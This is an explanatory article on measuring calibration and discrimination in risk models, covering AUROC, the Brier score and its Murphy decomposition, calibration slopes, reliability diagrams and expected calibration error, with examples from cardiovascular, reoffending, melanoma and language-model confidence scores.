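# Calibration and discrimination in risk models: measuring them with AUROC and precision-recall-gain, and comparing groups with different base rates

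## What a risk model predicts and the terms used to judge it

A risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a case will have some outcome, for example that a patient will have a heart attack or that a borrower will default. This probability is the case's risk score. Evaluators look mainly at two properties of a risk model, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the scores match the observed frequency of the outcome. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases it scores 0.2 will have the outcome. Discrimination is the model's ability to give higher scores to cases that have the outcome than to cases that do not.

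A case is positive if the outcome occurs, even if the outcome is unwelcome, and negative if it does not. The base rate of a population, group or test set is its share of positive cases. Epidemiologists call this prevalence, and its symbol in formulas is π.

### Three risk scores in use

Cardiologists in the United States use the PREVENT-ASCVD equations to estimate an adult's risk of a fatal or nonfatal heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. In *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, a summary of the 2026 American guideline on cholesterol, Khan and Eaton recommend the equations for people aged 30 to 79 with no known cardiovascular disease and an LDL cholesterol level between 70 and 189 mg/dL. If the equations are well calibrated, about four in every hundred people with a score of 0.04 will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years.

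The prison and probation service in England and Wales (HMPPS) scores people for their risk of reoffending. *Revalidation*, an evaluation for the Ministry of Justice (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024), describes the service's tools as estimates of the one- and two-year probability of a proven reoffence, for staff to use alongside their professional judgement. For years, the tool for reoffending of any kind was the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. It is now the All Reoffending Predictor, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026). The methods for evaluating the scores are the same whether the wider assessment system is classed as AI, as in Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, or as an actuarial framework with statistical scoring, as in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*.

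In the third example, the risk is that a language model's answer is wrong. Language models sometimes give wrong answers with great confidence, so a company that wants to act on the answers automatically needs an estimate of this risk for each one. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and estimates the probability that its answer is correct. The risk of error is 1 minus that probability. Answers with a high enough confidence score go through without review, and the rest go to a person. Other researchers ask the language model itself for the probability. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the model must give an answer to each four-choice question and a probability from 0 to 100, which should be 25 if it is purely guessing.

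### The outcome and the true risk

A model learns to predict the outcome recorded in its data, which is not always the outcome people care about. The reoffending tools are an example. The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* (2026) defines a proven reoffence as an offence committed within one year that leads to a conviction or caution within that year or the following six months. The police detect only some crime, so a person who reoffends undetected is recorded as a negative case. A score of 0.3 is therefore an estimate of the chance that someone will reoffend and that the authorities will prove it, and the chance that the person will reoffend at all is higher. The outcome also depends on how long people are followed. Craik and colleagues followed them for two years, and a longer window can only raise the base rate.

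Once the outcome is fixed, the risk score has a definite target. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, call it the true risk and define it as

P(Y = 1 | X),

where Y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, and X stands for the features that the model receives as input. In words, it is the share of positives among all cases with the same features.

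The true risk therefore depends on the information the model receives about a case. Suppose that a fifth of the 60-year-olds in some population smoke, and that 18% of the smokers and 8% of the non-smokers will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, which is 10% overall. For a 60-year-old smoker, the true risk is 0.10 given age alone and 0.18 given age and smoking. Both numbers are correct, and 0.10 is the best score a model can give if it receives only the person's age.

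Nobody can observe the true risk of a single case, because the case either has the outcome or does not. A probability for one person is a statement about many similar people. In an example from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is risk assessment*, a person who scores 6 points on a reoffending tool has a risk of 60%, because 60% of the people with 6 points reoffended in the study that validated the tool. Testing a risk model therefore requires comparing the scores of many cases with their outcomes.

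### Predicting a risk and deciding what to do

Petersen and colleagues treat estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it as separate tasks. They describe estimation as a statistical problem, while a decision also depends on how good or bad people consider the possible results to be. The usual way to turn scores into decisions is to set a threshold and act on every case that scores above it.

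Several thresholds can be applied to one set of scores. Khan and Eaton's summary gives three for the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Between 3% and 5%, drug treatment to lower cholesterol is reasonable after the doctor and patient have discussed it. The guideline recommends treatment at 5% or higher and a high-intensity statin at 10% or higher.

A short calculation connects the threshold to harms and benefits. Suppose that acting on a positive case brings a benefit B and that acting on a negative case does a harm H. For a case with risk p, the expected benefit of acting is p·B and the expected harm is (1 − p)·H. Acting is worthwhile when the first exceeds the second, which happens when p/(1 − p) is greater than H/B. The right threshold t is the risk at which the two balance:

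t / (1 − t) = H / B.

With a threshold of 10%, the left side is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the performance of prediction models*, also conclude that treating at 10% in effect values the harm of one needless treatment at a ninth of the benefit of one needed treatment. They would set a low threshold for antibiotics against an infection and a higher one for extensive surgery. They add that the balance of harm and benefit can differ between patients, so a single threshold for everybody is a compromise.

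The Bureau of Justice Assistance points out that a "high risk" label is of little use to a probation service if it applies to far more people than the service can supervise. For language models, Alves and Vermeersch suggest a stricter standard for entries in patient records than for sorting support tickets, where a mistake is easy to undo.

### A ten-case test set

The ten invented cases below, listed in order of risk score, illustrate the remaining terms.

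| Case | Risk score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | + |
| 2 | 0.8 | + |
| 3 | 0.7 | − |
| 4 | 0.6 | + |
| 5 | 0.5 | − |
| 6 | 0.4 | − |
| 7 | 0.3 | + |
| 8 | 0.2 | − |
| 9 | 0.1 | − |
| 10 | 0.05 | − |

Four of the ten cases are positive, so the base rate is 0.4. A threshold of 0.55 puts cases 1 to 4 above the line and the other six below it. Each case then falls into one of four cells, according to its score and its outcome:

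| | Positive cases | Negative cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.55 | 3 true positives | 1 false positive | 4 |
| Score below 0.55 | 1 false negative | 5 true negatives | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that score above the threshold, here 3/4 = 0.75. Machine-learning researchers call it recall, and doctors call it sensitivity. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that score above the threshold, here 1/6, or about 0.17. Medical papers more often report specificity, which is 1 − FPR, here 5/6.

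Precision, called positive predictive value in medical papers, is the share of cases above the threshold that are positive. Here it is 3/4 = 0.75. Recall, or the true positive rate, divides the same three true positives by the number of positive cases instead of the number of cases above the threshold. The two measures are equal in this example only because both of those numbers happen to be four.

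All three figures change when the threshold moves. At a threshold of 0.25, for instance, the model also flags the fourth positive case, so the true positive rate rises to 1. But two more negative cases also score above the threshold, which raises the false positive rate to 3/6 = 0.5 and lowers precision to 4/7, about 0.57.

### How precision depends on the base rate

The true positive rate is calculated from positive cases only, and the false positive rate from negative cases only. Adding negative cases with the same score distribution as the existing ones would change neither rate, but it would change precision, which is calculated from both positive and negative cases.

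The exact relation follows from the four counts. Among N cases, π·N are positive, and a share TPR of them score above the threshold, which makes π·N·TPR true positives. The other (1 − π)·N cases are negative and supply (1 − π)·N·FPR false positives. Precision is the number of true positives divided by the number of true and false positives together. N cancels, which leaves

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

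For the ten cases at a threshold of 0.55, precision is 0.4 × 0.75 / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/6) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, the same as the direct count.

If we apply the same model and threshold to 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.1, and the true and false positive rates stay the same, 75 of the 100 positive cases and 150 of the 900 negative cases score above the threshold. Precision is then 75/225, or one third. Two out of three alarms are now false, although the model distinguishes positive from negative cases as well as it did before.

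It can help to write the formula in odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

The ratio TPR/FPR is 0.75 ÷ (1/6) = 4.5, so a score above 0.55 multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by 4.5. At a base rate of 0.4, the odds rise from 2/3 to 3, which gives a precision of 0.75. At a base rate of 0.1, they rise from 1/9 to 1/2, which gives a precision of one third. If the threshold is so low that every case lies above it, TPR and FPR are both 1 and precision equals the base rate.

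Alves and Vermeersch's results show how large this effect can be. They treat a correct answer as the positive case. On test questions of the kind it had been trained on, the language model got 81% of the answers right, and a confidence threshold of 0.5 gave a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.76. On six other collections of questions, the model got only 65% right, and precision at the same threshold fell to 0.88. The formula gives a false positive rate of about 0.17 for the first set of questions. If that rate and the recall had stayed the same, a base rate of 0.65 would have given a precision of about 0.89. The lower base rate is therefore enough to produce most of the fall, though recall also dropped, to 0.63.

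### Calibration and discrimination, and their other names

Several fields developed the ideas of calibration and discrimination, each using its own terms. Weather forecasters started early because they issue probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score for probability forecasts in 1950, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy later split it into parts that include reliability and resolution. Medical statisticians needed similar checks for models of diagnosis and prognosis. Machine-learning researchers applied them to classifiers and, more recently, to the confidence of language models.

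Calibration, or reliability, holds when P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every score r the model gives, where R is the risk score. In an example from Steyerberg and colleagues, if a model predicts a 20% risk of remaining tumour for men who have had chemotherapy for testicular cancer, about 20 of every 100 men with that prediction should have one. Calibration by group is stricter, because it requires the equation to hold within each group. Craik and colleagues list "accuracy" as another name for calibration, which can cause confusion because accuracy in machine learning normally means the share of cases a model classifies correctly. The ten-case test set is too small to show whether its scores are calibrated. Only one case has a score of 0.9, and its positive outcome would be unsurprising whether the true risk were 0.9 or 0.6.

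Discrimination is a model's ability to separate positive from negative cases by their scores. Craik and colleagues call it discriminative validity, and Petersen and colleagues list refinement, sharpness, separation and resolution as names for the same property or closely related ones. Discrimination in this sense does not mean unfair treatment, and a model should have as much of it as possible. In fairness research, separation also means that the distribution of scores among positive cases is the same in every group, as is the distribution among negative cases. Discrimination in the ten-case test set is good but imperfect. The two highest scores belong to positive cases and the three lowest to negative ones, but the positive case at 0.3 ranks below three negative cases.

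## Why calibration and discrimination are checked separately

A model can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all, and one that discriminates perfectly can still give scores that are badly wrong as probabilities. To illustrate this, two invented models score the same 1,000 people, of whom 300 will have the outcome (a base rate of 0.3).

Suppose 300 of 1,000 people have the outcome. Model A gives everyone a score of 0.3. It is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the people with that score have the outcome, but its scores don't separate them from the other 70%. Model B gives 0.51 to everyone who has the outcome and 0.49 to everyone who doesn't. Its discrimination is perfect, because every positive case ranks above every negative one, but it is poorly calibrated, because the outcome rate is 100% among people who score 0.51 and 0% among those who score 0.49.

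The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Model A has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random scores, and model B has an AUROC of 1.

Both failures have long been known. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) traces the first to work by DeGroot, Fienberg and Dawid around 1980, and illustrates it with a forecaster who always puts the chance of rain at 0.5. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, describes a model that closely resembles model B and assigns a risk of 0.52 to everyone with the disease and 0.51 to everyone else.

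Petersen and colleagues call a model like B "maximally miscalibrated", which overstates the problem. B's scores are 0.49 away from the observed frequency in both groups, but a model that gave 1 to every negative case and 0 to every positive one would be off by 1. Even a model with perfect discrimination can be further off than B. If it gave 0.98 to the negative cases and 0.99 to the positive ones, it would assign a 98% risk to 700 people who will never have the outcome. The description is correct only if negative cases must score below 0.5 and positive cases above it.

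### The Brier score and its three parts

Some measures combine calibration and discrimination in one number. The best known is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between risk score and outcome:

BS = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where rᵢ and yᵢ are the score and the outcome (1 or 0) of case i. The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

If 30% of cases are positive and Model A gives every case a score of 0.3, its Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Model B gives positive cases 0.51 and negative cases 0.49, so every score is off by 0.49 and its Brier score is 0.49² = 0.2401. Model A has the better (lower) Brier score, even though it gives every case the same score and Model B ranks every positive case above every negative one.

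Murphy's decomposition explains the result. Sort the cases into groups with the same score. Group k has nₖ cases with score rₖ, and a share oₖ of them are positive. In the form that *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses, with the symbols adapted, the decomposition is

BS = (1/n) Σ nₖ(rₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(oₖ − π)² + π(1 − π).

The first term is reliability, the second resolution and the third uncertainty. Reliability is a penalty, so it is low for a well-calibrated model. Resolution is high when the groups differ a lot in their share of positives. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so the model cannot change it.

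Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, credits the two steps in deriving the formula to Sanders (1963) and Murphy (1973). Within a group, the mean squared error is (rₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ), the squared calibration gap plus the variance of the outcomes. The average of that variance over the groups is smaller than the overall variance π(1 − π) by an amount called the resolution. The result is exact if all cases in a group have the same score, and approximate if the groups are bins of similar scores.

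The table applies the formula to A, to B and to two altered versions of B.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.3 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B: 0.49 for negatives, 0.51 for positives | 0.2401 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.2401 | 1 |
| B relabelled: 0 for negatives, 1 for positives | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 1 |
| B reversed: 0.51 for negatives, 0.49 for positives | 0.2601 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.2601 | 0 |

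B has the highest resolution possible at this base rate, but its reliability penalty is even larger. Changing 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1 removes the penalty and makes the model perfect. Anyone with a record of past scores and outcomes could make that correction. No such correction helps A, because replacing its 0.3 with any other number c raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.21 + (c − 0.3)². A can improve only with more information about the people it scores.

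The reversed model in the last row has the same resolution as B, although it ranks everybody in reverse order. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) has a similar example, in which a forecaster reverses the sign of an informed forecast and keeps its resolution but becomes massively miscalibrated. Resolution measures how much the scores reveal about the outcome, regardless of whether higher scores go with higher or lower risk. AUROC also depends on that direction.

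### What a combined score can tell

The Brier score is also an average over decision thresholds, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. At a threshold t, each false positive has a loss of 2t and each false negative has a loss of 2(1 − t). The Brier score is the average loss per case, averaged again over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

Models A and B both flag everyone at thresholds below 0.3 and no one at thresholds above 0.51. Between 0.3 and 0.49, A flags no one and B flags everyone. Flagging everyone is the worse mistake at those thresholds, which gives A an advantage of 0.036. Between 0.49 and 0.51, B sorts everyone correctly, but the range is so narrow that B gains only 0.006. A therefore wins overall by 0.030, although B is still the better choice for someone whose threshold is 0.5.

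*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure as "proper" if the correct probabilities give the best expected value, and strictly proper if no other probabilities give a value as good. The Brier score is strictly proper because, for a case with true risk q and score r, the expected squared error is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest only when r = q.

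This guarantee only covers comparisons between the true risks and another set of scores, so the more useful of two wrong models can still get the worse Brier score. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true risk of 10%. Predicting 0% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for predicting 25%, although many people would rather be told 25% than that the event is impossible.

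One of Hoessly's simulations also shows that different problems can produce the same Brier score. With true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.166. Adding 0.1 to every prediction raised the median to 0.176, and so did randomly adding or subtracting 0.1. The constant shift spoils calibration but leaves the ranking almost intact, whereas the random shift mostly harms discrimination. After the random shift, half the people with a predicted risk of 0.5 have a true risk of 0.4 and half have a true risk of 0.6, so the prediction is still calibrated, but the model no longer tells the two groups apart.

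Comparing Brier scores across populations is riskier than comparing them within one, because the uncertainty term changes with the base rate. Hoessly simulated outcomes from two models fitted to American health survey data, one for osteoporosis (7% of people) and one for smoking (26%). Osteoporosis predictions that were 0.1 too high had a median score of 0.064, while smoking predictions that equaled the true probabilities had a median of 0.168. The lower score doesn't show that the osteoporosis predictions were good, since predicting 7% for everyone would score 0.07 × 0.93, or about 0.065.

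The scaled Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the uncertainty term, so a model that always predicts the base rate scores 0. A also scores 0, and B scores −0.14. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a "useful" forecast should have more resolution than reliability penalty, which means a scaled score above 0. By that rule neither A nor B is useful, although B would only need relabelling to become so.

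A Brier score can therefore help to choose between models on the same data when no threshold matters more than the others, but it cannot show whether a model needs recalibration or better information. The same applies to other strictly proper scores for binary outcomes, such as the logarithmic score, because they also split into reliability and resolution terms, as Bröcker (2008) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*.

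### Which uses need which property

How much each property matters depends on how people use the scores. Steyerberg and colleagues consider discrimination the main requirement when limited resources should go to those at highest risk. Suppose a prevention programme has 200 places for the 1,000 people. With model B, all 200 places go to people who would otherwise have the outcome. Model A cannot rank anyone, so the programme must draw lots and reaches 60 such people on average. B's poor calibration does no harm here because the programme uses only the order of the scores.

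A model must be both calibrated and discriminating to guide good decisions about whom to act on at a given probability threshold. Net benefit measures the quality of these decisions. It is the share of all cases that are true positives, minus the share that are false positives multiplied by t/(1 − t), the harm-to-benefit ratio implied by the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.4, A flags nobody and has a net benefit of 0, while B flags everybody and has a net benefit of 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.4/0.6 = −0.17, which is worse than doing nothing. At a threshold of 0.5, B flags exactly the 300 positive cases and has a net benefit of 0.3, while A's is still 0. Because A is calibrated, it leads to the better of two blanket policies, acting on everyone or on no one, but a model must also discriminate to do better than that.

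Cook's data on 26,901 women show that AUROC can barely change when a model improves in ways that matter for such decisions. Adding HDL cholesterol to a model of cardiovascular risk raised AUROC only from 0.77 to 0.78. But about a third of the women with a ten-year risk between 5% and 20% moved to another risk category, and the new estimate was closer to the observed risk for all but 6 of the 1,920 women who changed category. Cook seems to have fitted and checked the models on the same women, which would favour the larger model.

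Steyerberg and colleagues call calibration the natural requirement for telling people their risk. Model A tells everyone that their chance is three in ten, which is true of the group as a whole. Model B tells people who are certain to have the outcome that their chance is 51%, and people who are certain to avoid it that their chance is 49%. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. The model may separate successful from unsuccessful treatments well, but it gives patients false hope if its predicted chances are too high and adds to their distress if they are too low.

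### Epistemic value, and whether the two properties are independent

Petersen and colleagues arrive at the same two requirements without considering any particular use. They argue that, leaving aside the decisions made with it, a model's fairness depends only on how well it predicts the true risks in each group. They call this the model's epistemic value to the group, and consider a model fair if this value is similar for all groups. Calibration is one part of this value, but it is not enough, because a model that gives everyone in a group the group's base rate is perfectly calibrated yet does not separate higher-risk members from lower-risk ones. They therefore add discrimination as the second part.

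A short formula supports the argument. If a model's scores depend only on the features that define the true risk, their mean squared distance from the true risks is

reliability + (variance of the true risks − resolution).

The first term is the calibration error, and the bracketed expression is the variation in risk that the model misses. The scores are close to the true risks only when both are small.

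But we can also see from the formula that the argument has a gap. Similar calibration and similar AUROC do not guarantee similar epistemic value, at least if that means closeness to the true risk. Suppose that everyone in one group has a true risk of 0.3, while in another group half the people have a true risk of 0.1 and half 0.5. Model A, which gives everyone a score of 0.3, is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.5 in both groups, so by the two requirements it treats them equally. Yet its scores match the true risk for everyone in the first group and are off by 0.2 for everyone in the second.

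Petersen and colleagues also claim that calibration and discrimination are "fully orthogonal", so that a measure of one should not change when only the other does. Models A and B support this, since each is perfect on one and fails on the other. AUROC meets the condition because it depends only on the order of the scores, so any recalibration that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Some recalibration methods merge neighbouring scores, however, and the resulting ties can shift AUROC slightly.

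The information a model uses limits its AUROC, because no ranking based on that information can beat a ranking by true risk. If the true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the AUROC can be at most 0.83. In the group with true risks of 0.1 and 0.5, it can be at most 0.74. Cook objects that there is a trade-off between calibration and discrimination, and that a model usually cannot be perfect in both, but a badly calibrated model faces the same limits. Model B can reach 1 only because its information determines the outcome completely.

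Cook's objection therefore does not refute the claim that calibration and discrimination are independent, but "fully" independent is too strong, because once a model is calibrated, the spread of its scores determines its AUROC. In practice, models often do well on one property but not the other. Petersen and colleagues tested a model of depression risk on national registry data and found that it was very well calibrated overall, but its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across groups.

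### Skin-cancer models on familiar and new images

Dominique and colleagues examined calibration and discrimination in models that detect melanoma from photographs of skin lesions. They took the three best entries from a 2020 contest with 3,308 teams and trained a simpler neural network as a baseline. They tested all four models on the contest's 10,982 test images, 261 of which showed melanoma, and then on 603 images from a New York cancer centre, with 95 melanomas. They did not retrain the models for the second set.

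| Model | AUROC, contest images | AUROC, new images |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.949 | 0.850 |
| Second place | 0.949 | 0.819 |
| Third place | 0.953 | 0.704 |
| Baseline | 0.866 | 0.735 |

The three contest models had nearly the same AUROC on the original images, but their AUROCs differed widely on the new ones. The third-place model went from the highest AUROC to the lowest, although its difference from the baseline on the new images could have been due to chance.

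Dominique and colleagues tested calibration only for the winning model and two of its component networks. They tested whether each model overestimates or underestimates risk for at least one subgroup. They found both kinds of error in all three models and on both sets of images, most often in connection with age. The winner had an AUROC of 0.949 but was miscalibrated on the images on which it had won. The contest's leaderboard used AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could win without being calibrated.

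The study does not show how large the errors were. The test allowed no tolerance, so with nearly 11,000 images it could detect trivial deviations. We also cannot conclude that calibration got worse on the new images, because the test statistics depend on the number of images and the results do not include the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

Dominique and colleagues also cite the winner's 3,157 false positives on the contest images, compared with 2,469 and 2,294 for its rivals, as evidence that it overestimates risk. But they counted false positives at the threshold where each model detects 95% of melanomas. Halving all of a model's scores would halve that threshold and leave the count the same. The extra false positives therefore reflect weaker discrimination, and other evidence is needed to show whether the probabilities are too high.

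### Which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for medical prediction models and recommend reporting four things:

- AUROC, for discrimination
- a smoothed calibration plot, which shows observed frequency against risk score
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit over a range of thresholds
- a plot of the risk scores of positive and negative cases, shown separately

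The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends the same set. Van Calster and colleagues find that overall measures such as the Brier score are useful for comparing models on the same data, but are often less informative than separate checks of calibration and discrimination.

They advise against improper measures, whose expected value can be better for wrong probabilities than for correct ones. Classification accuracy is an example. Suppose a patient's true risk is 0.2 and the treatment threshold is 0.1. A correct predicted risk of 0.2 classifies the patient as positive, which is right 20% of the time. A wrong predicted risk of 0.05 classifies the patient as negative, which is right 80% of the time. Accuracy therefore favours the wrong prediction, even though the threshold implies that the patient should be treated.

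Van Calster and colleagues found this effect in data on 894 women with ovarian tumours. A model of malignancy risk had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. After they recalibrated it, all the strictly proper measures improved, while most of the improper ones got worse. AUROC stayed the same because recalibration preserved the order of the scores. For this reason, they call AUROC only semi-proper, meaning that the correct probabilities give the best expected value but so do many wrong ones. If the model divided all its probabilities by 100, AUROC would still be 0.91, but even women at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

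Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, object to AUROC for a different reason. They build on the statistician David Hand's argument that AUROC in effect averages the loss from errors using weights that depend on the model's own scores, so comparing two models by AUROC holds them to different standards. To choose between models, they prefer the miscalibration and discrimination terms of Murphy's decomposition, which apply the same standard to every model. But as the reversed version of model B shows, the discrimination term alone is not enough to tell whether a model ranks people in the right direction.

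## Checking calibration

To check calibration, an evaluator compares risk scores with outcomes in a test set that was not used to fit the model. The evaluator usually works from coarse checks to fine ones, first comparing the mean score with the base rate, then fitting a calibration intercept and slope, and then drawing a reliability diagram, which shows observed frequency over the whole range of scores. If a single error figure is needed, the evaluator calculates it last.

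### Mean score and base rate

The scores in the ten-case test set add up to 4.55, so their mean is 0.455, compared with a base rate of 0.40. Medical papers often report the ratio of observed to expected positives, the O:E ratio, which is 4/4.55 = 0.88 here. A ratio below 1 means the scores are too high on average, and a ratio above 1 means they are too low.

Chance alone could easily produce this gap. If every score were correct, the number of positives would have a variance of Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) = 1.70 and a standard deviation of 1.3, so anything from two to seven positives would be unsurprising.

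A model's mean score can match the base rate even when its individual scores are badly wrong. Suppose half the cases score 0.1 and 30% of them are positive, while the other half score 0.9 and 70% of them are positive. The mean score and the base rate are both 0.5, but the low scores are 0.2 too low and the high scores are 0.2 too high.

### Intercept and slope

The next step is a logistic regression of the outcome on the score's logit, which is the logarithm of its odds, ln(r/(1 − r)). The documentation of CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistical language R, gives two versions:

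logit P(Y = 1) = α + logit(r)

logit P(Y = 1) = a + ζ·logit(r)

The calibration intercept is α from the version that fixes the slope at 1, and the calibration slope is ζ from the version that estimates it. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

The intercept, α, shows whether the scores are too high or too low overall, and multiplying their odds by e^α corrects this overall error. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model of ovarian malignancy and found an intercept of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.01), so the odds were too low by a factor of about 2.25. A woman with a score of 0.10, the threshold often recommended for advanced surgery, had a risk of about 0.20.

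The slope shows whether the scores are too spread out or too close together. In the example with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, it is ln(0.7/0.3) / ln(0.9/0.1) = 0.39. A slope below 1 means high scores are too high and low scores are too low. This is a typical result of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. A slope above 1 means the scores stay too close to the average. The ovarian model had a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its scores needed hardly any change, although the scores did need a shift upwards.

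For the ten-case test set, the intercept is −0.33 and the slope is 1.14. The confidence intervals are about −1.8 to 1.2 for the intercept and −0.3 to 2.6 for the slope, so ten cases are too few to estimate either usefully.

### Weaker and stronger senses of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | Requirement | How to check it |
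|---|---|---|
| Mean | The mean score equals the base rate | O:E ratio or intercept |
| Weak | The scores also have the right spread on average | Intercept and slope |
| Moderate | Among cases with score r, a share r is positive | Reliability diagram |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of the model's input features | Only partly possible, through subgroups |

Unqualified, "calibration" normally means moderate calibration. Strong calibration requires every score to equal the true risk, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unachievable in practice. Suppose the risk among 60-year-olds is 18% for smokers, 8% for non-smokers and 10% overall. A model that receives each person's smoking status but still gives everyone a score of 0.10 is moderately calibrated. It is not strongly calibrated, because its scores are too low for smokers and too high for non-smokers. An evaluator who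 thought to check calibration separately for those two groups would discover this.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, has the risk score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. The scores are too low where the curve lies above the diagonal, as it did over almost the whole range for the ovarian model. A curve flatter than the diagonal means the scores are too extreme.

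The simplest way to draw the diagram is to sort the cases by score, divide them into five or ten groups of equal size and plot each group's share of positives against its mean score. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the diagram then depends on how the evaluator forms the groups, and that cases with very different scores can end up in the same group. The alternative is to plot a smooth curve, for example with loess, which estimates the share of positives at each score from the cases with nearby scores.

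Either version needs uncertainty bands. If 3 of the 10 cases in a group are positive, the 95% interval for the underlying frequency is 0.11 to 0.60, whereas with 300 of 1,000 it is 0.27 to 0.33. Petersen and colleagues draw loess curves with bootstrapped bands. Bootstrapping means drawing many new test sets at random from the original, with replacement, and measuring how much the curve varies between them.

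The diagram can show errors that the intercept and slope miss, such as predicted risks that are too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends. It is also more informative than a significance test. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test was long the standard test of calibration in medicine, but Van Calster and colleagues call it outdated. A significance test can miss serious miscalibration in a small study and flag a trivial deviation in a very large one, and its p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

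### Expected calibration error

The most common single figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the N cases into bins by score and averages the gaps between observed frequency and mean score:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |o_b − r_b|,

where bin b has n_b cases, a share o_b of positives and a mean score r_b. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the underlying quantity without bins, as the average of |P(Y = 1 | R) − R| over the whole population. The binned figure is only an estimate of it, and the estimate can be far off.

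The ECE of the ten-case test set depends heavily on how the cases are binned. With two bins of five cases, the mean scores are 0.70 and 0.21 and the observed frequencies are 0.6 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055. With ten bins of one case each, the ECE is the average absolute difference between score and outcome, which is 0.335.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose half the cases in a bin score 0.42 and half score 0.58, but the outcome occurs in 58% of the first half and 42% of the second. The bin's mean score and observed frequency are both 0.5, so it adds nothing to the ECE even though every score is off by 0.16. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that binning can make the calibration error look smaller than it is, but never larger. They also measured the error of a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 test images.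 With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high.

### Why small groups look worse calibrated

Chance, by contrast, pushes the ECE upward. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of positives in a bin will differ a little from the mean score. The ECE uses absolute differences, so these deviations add up instead of cancelling out.

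The size of the effect is easy to estimate. In a bin with mean score p and n_b cases, the share of positives has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n_b). The average absolute deviation of a normal distribution is 0.80 times its standard deviation. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are ten equal bins, √(p(1 − p)) averages 0.40, which gives

expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × 0.40 × √(10/N).

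| Test cases (N) | ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

A group of 100 people would therefore seem to have ten times the calibration error of a group of 10,000, even though the model is perfectly calibrated for both. This is why Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in their paper on *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance between groups, conclude that the ECE is unsuitable for such comparisons.

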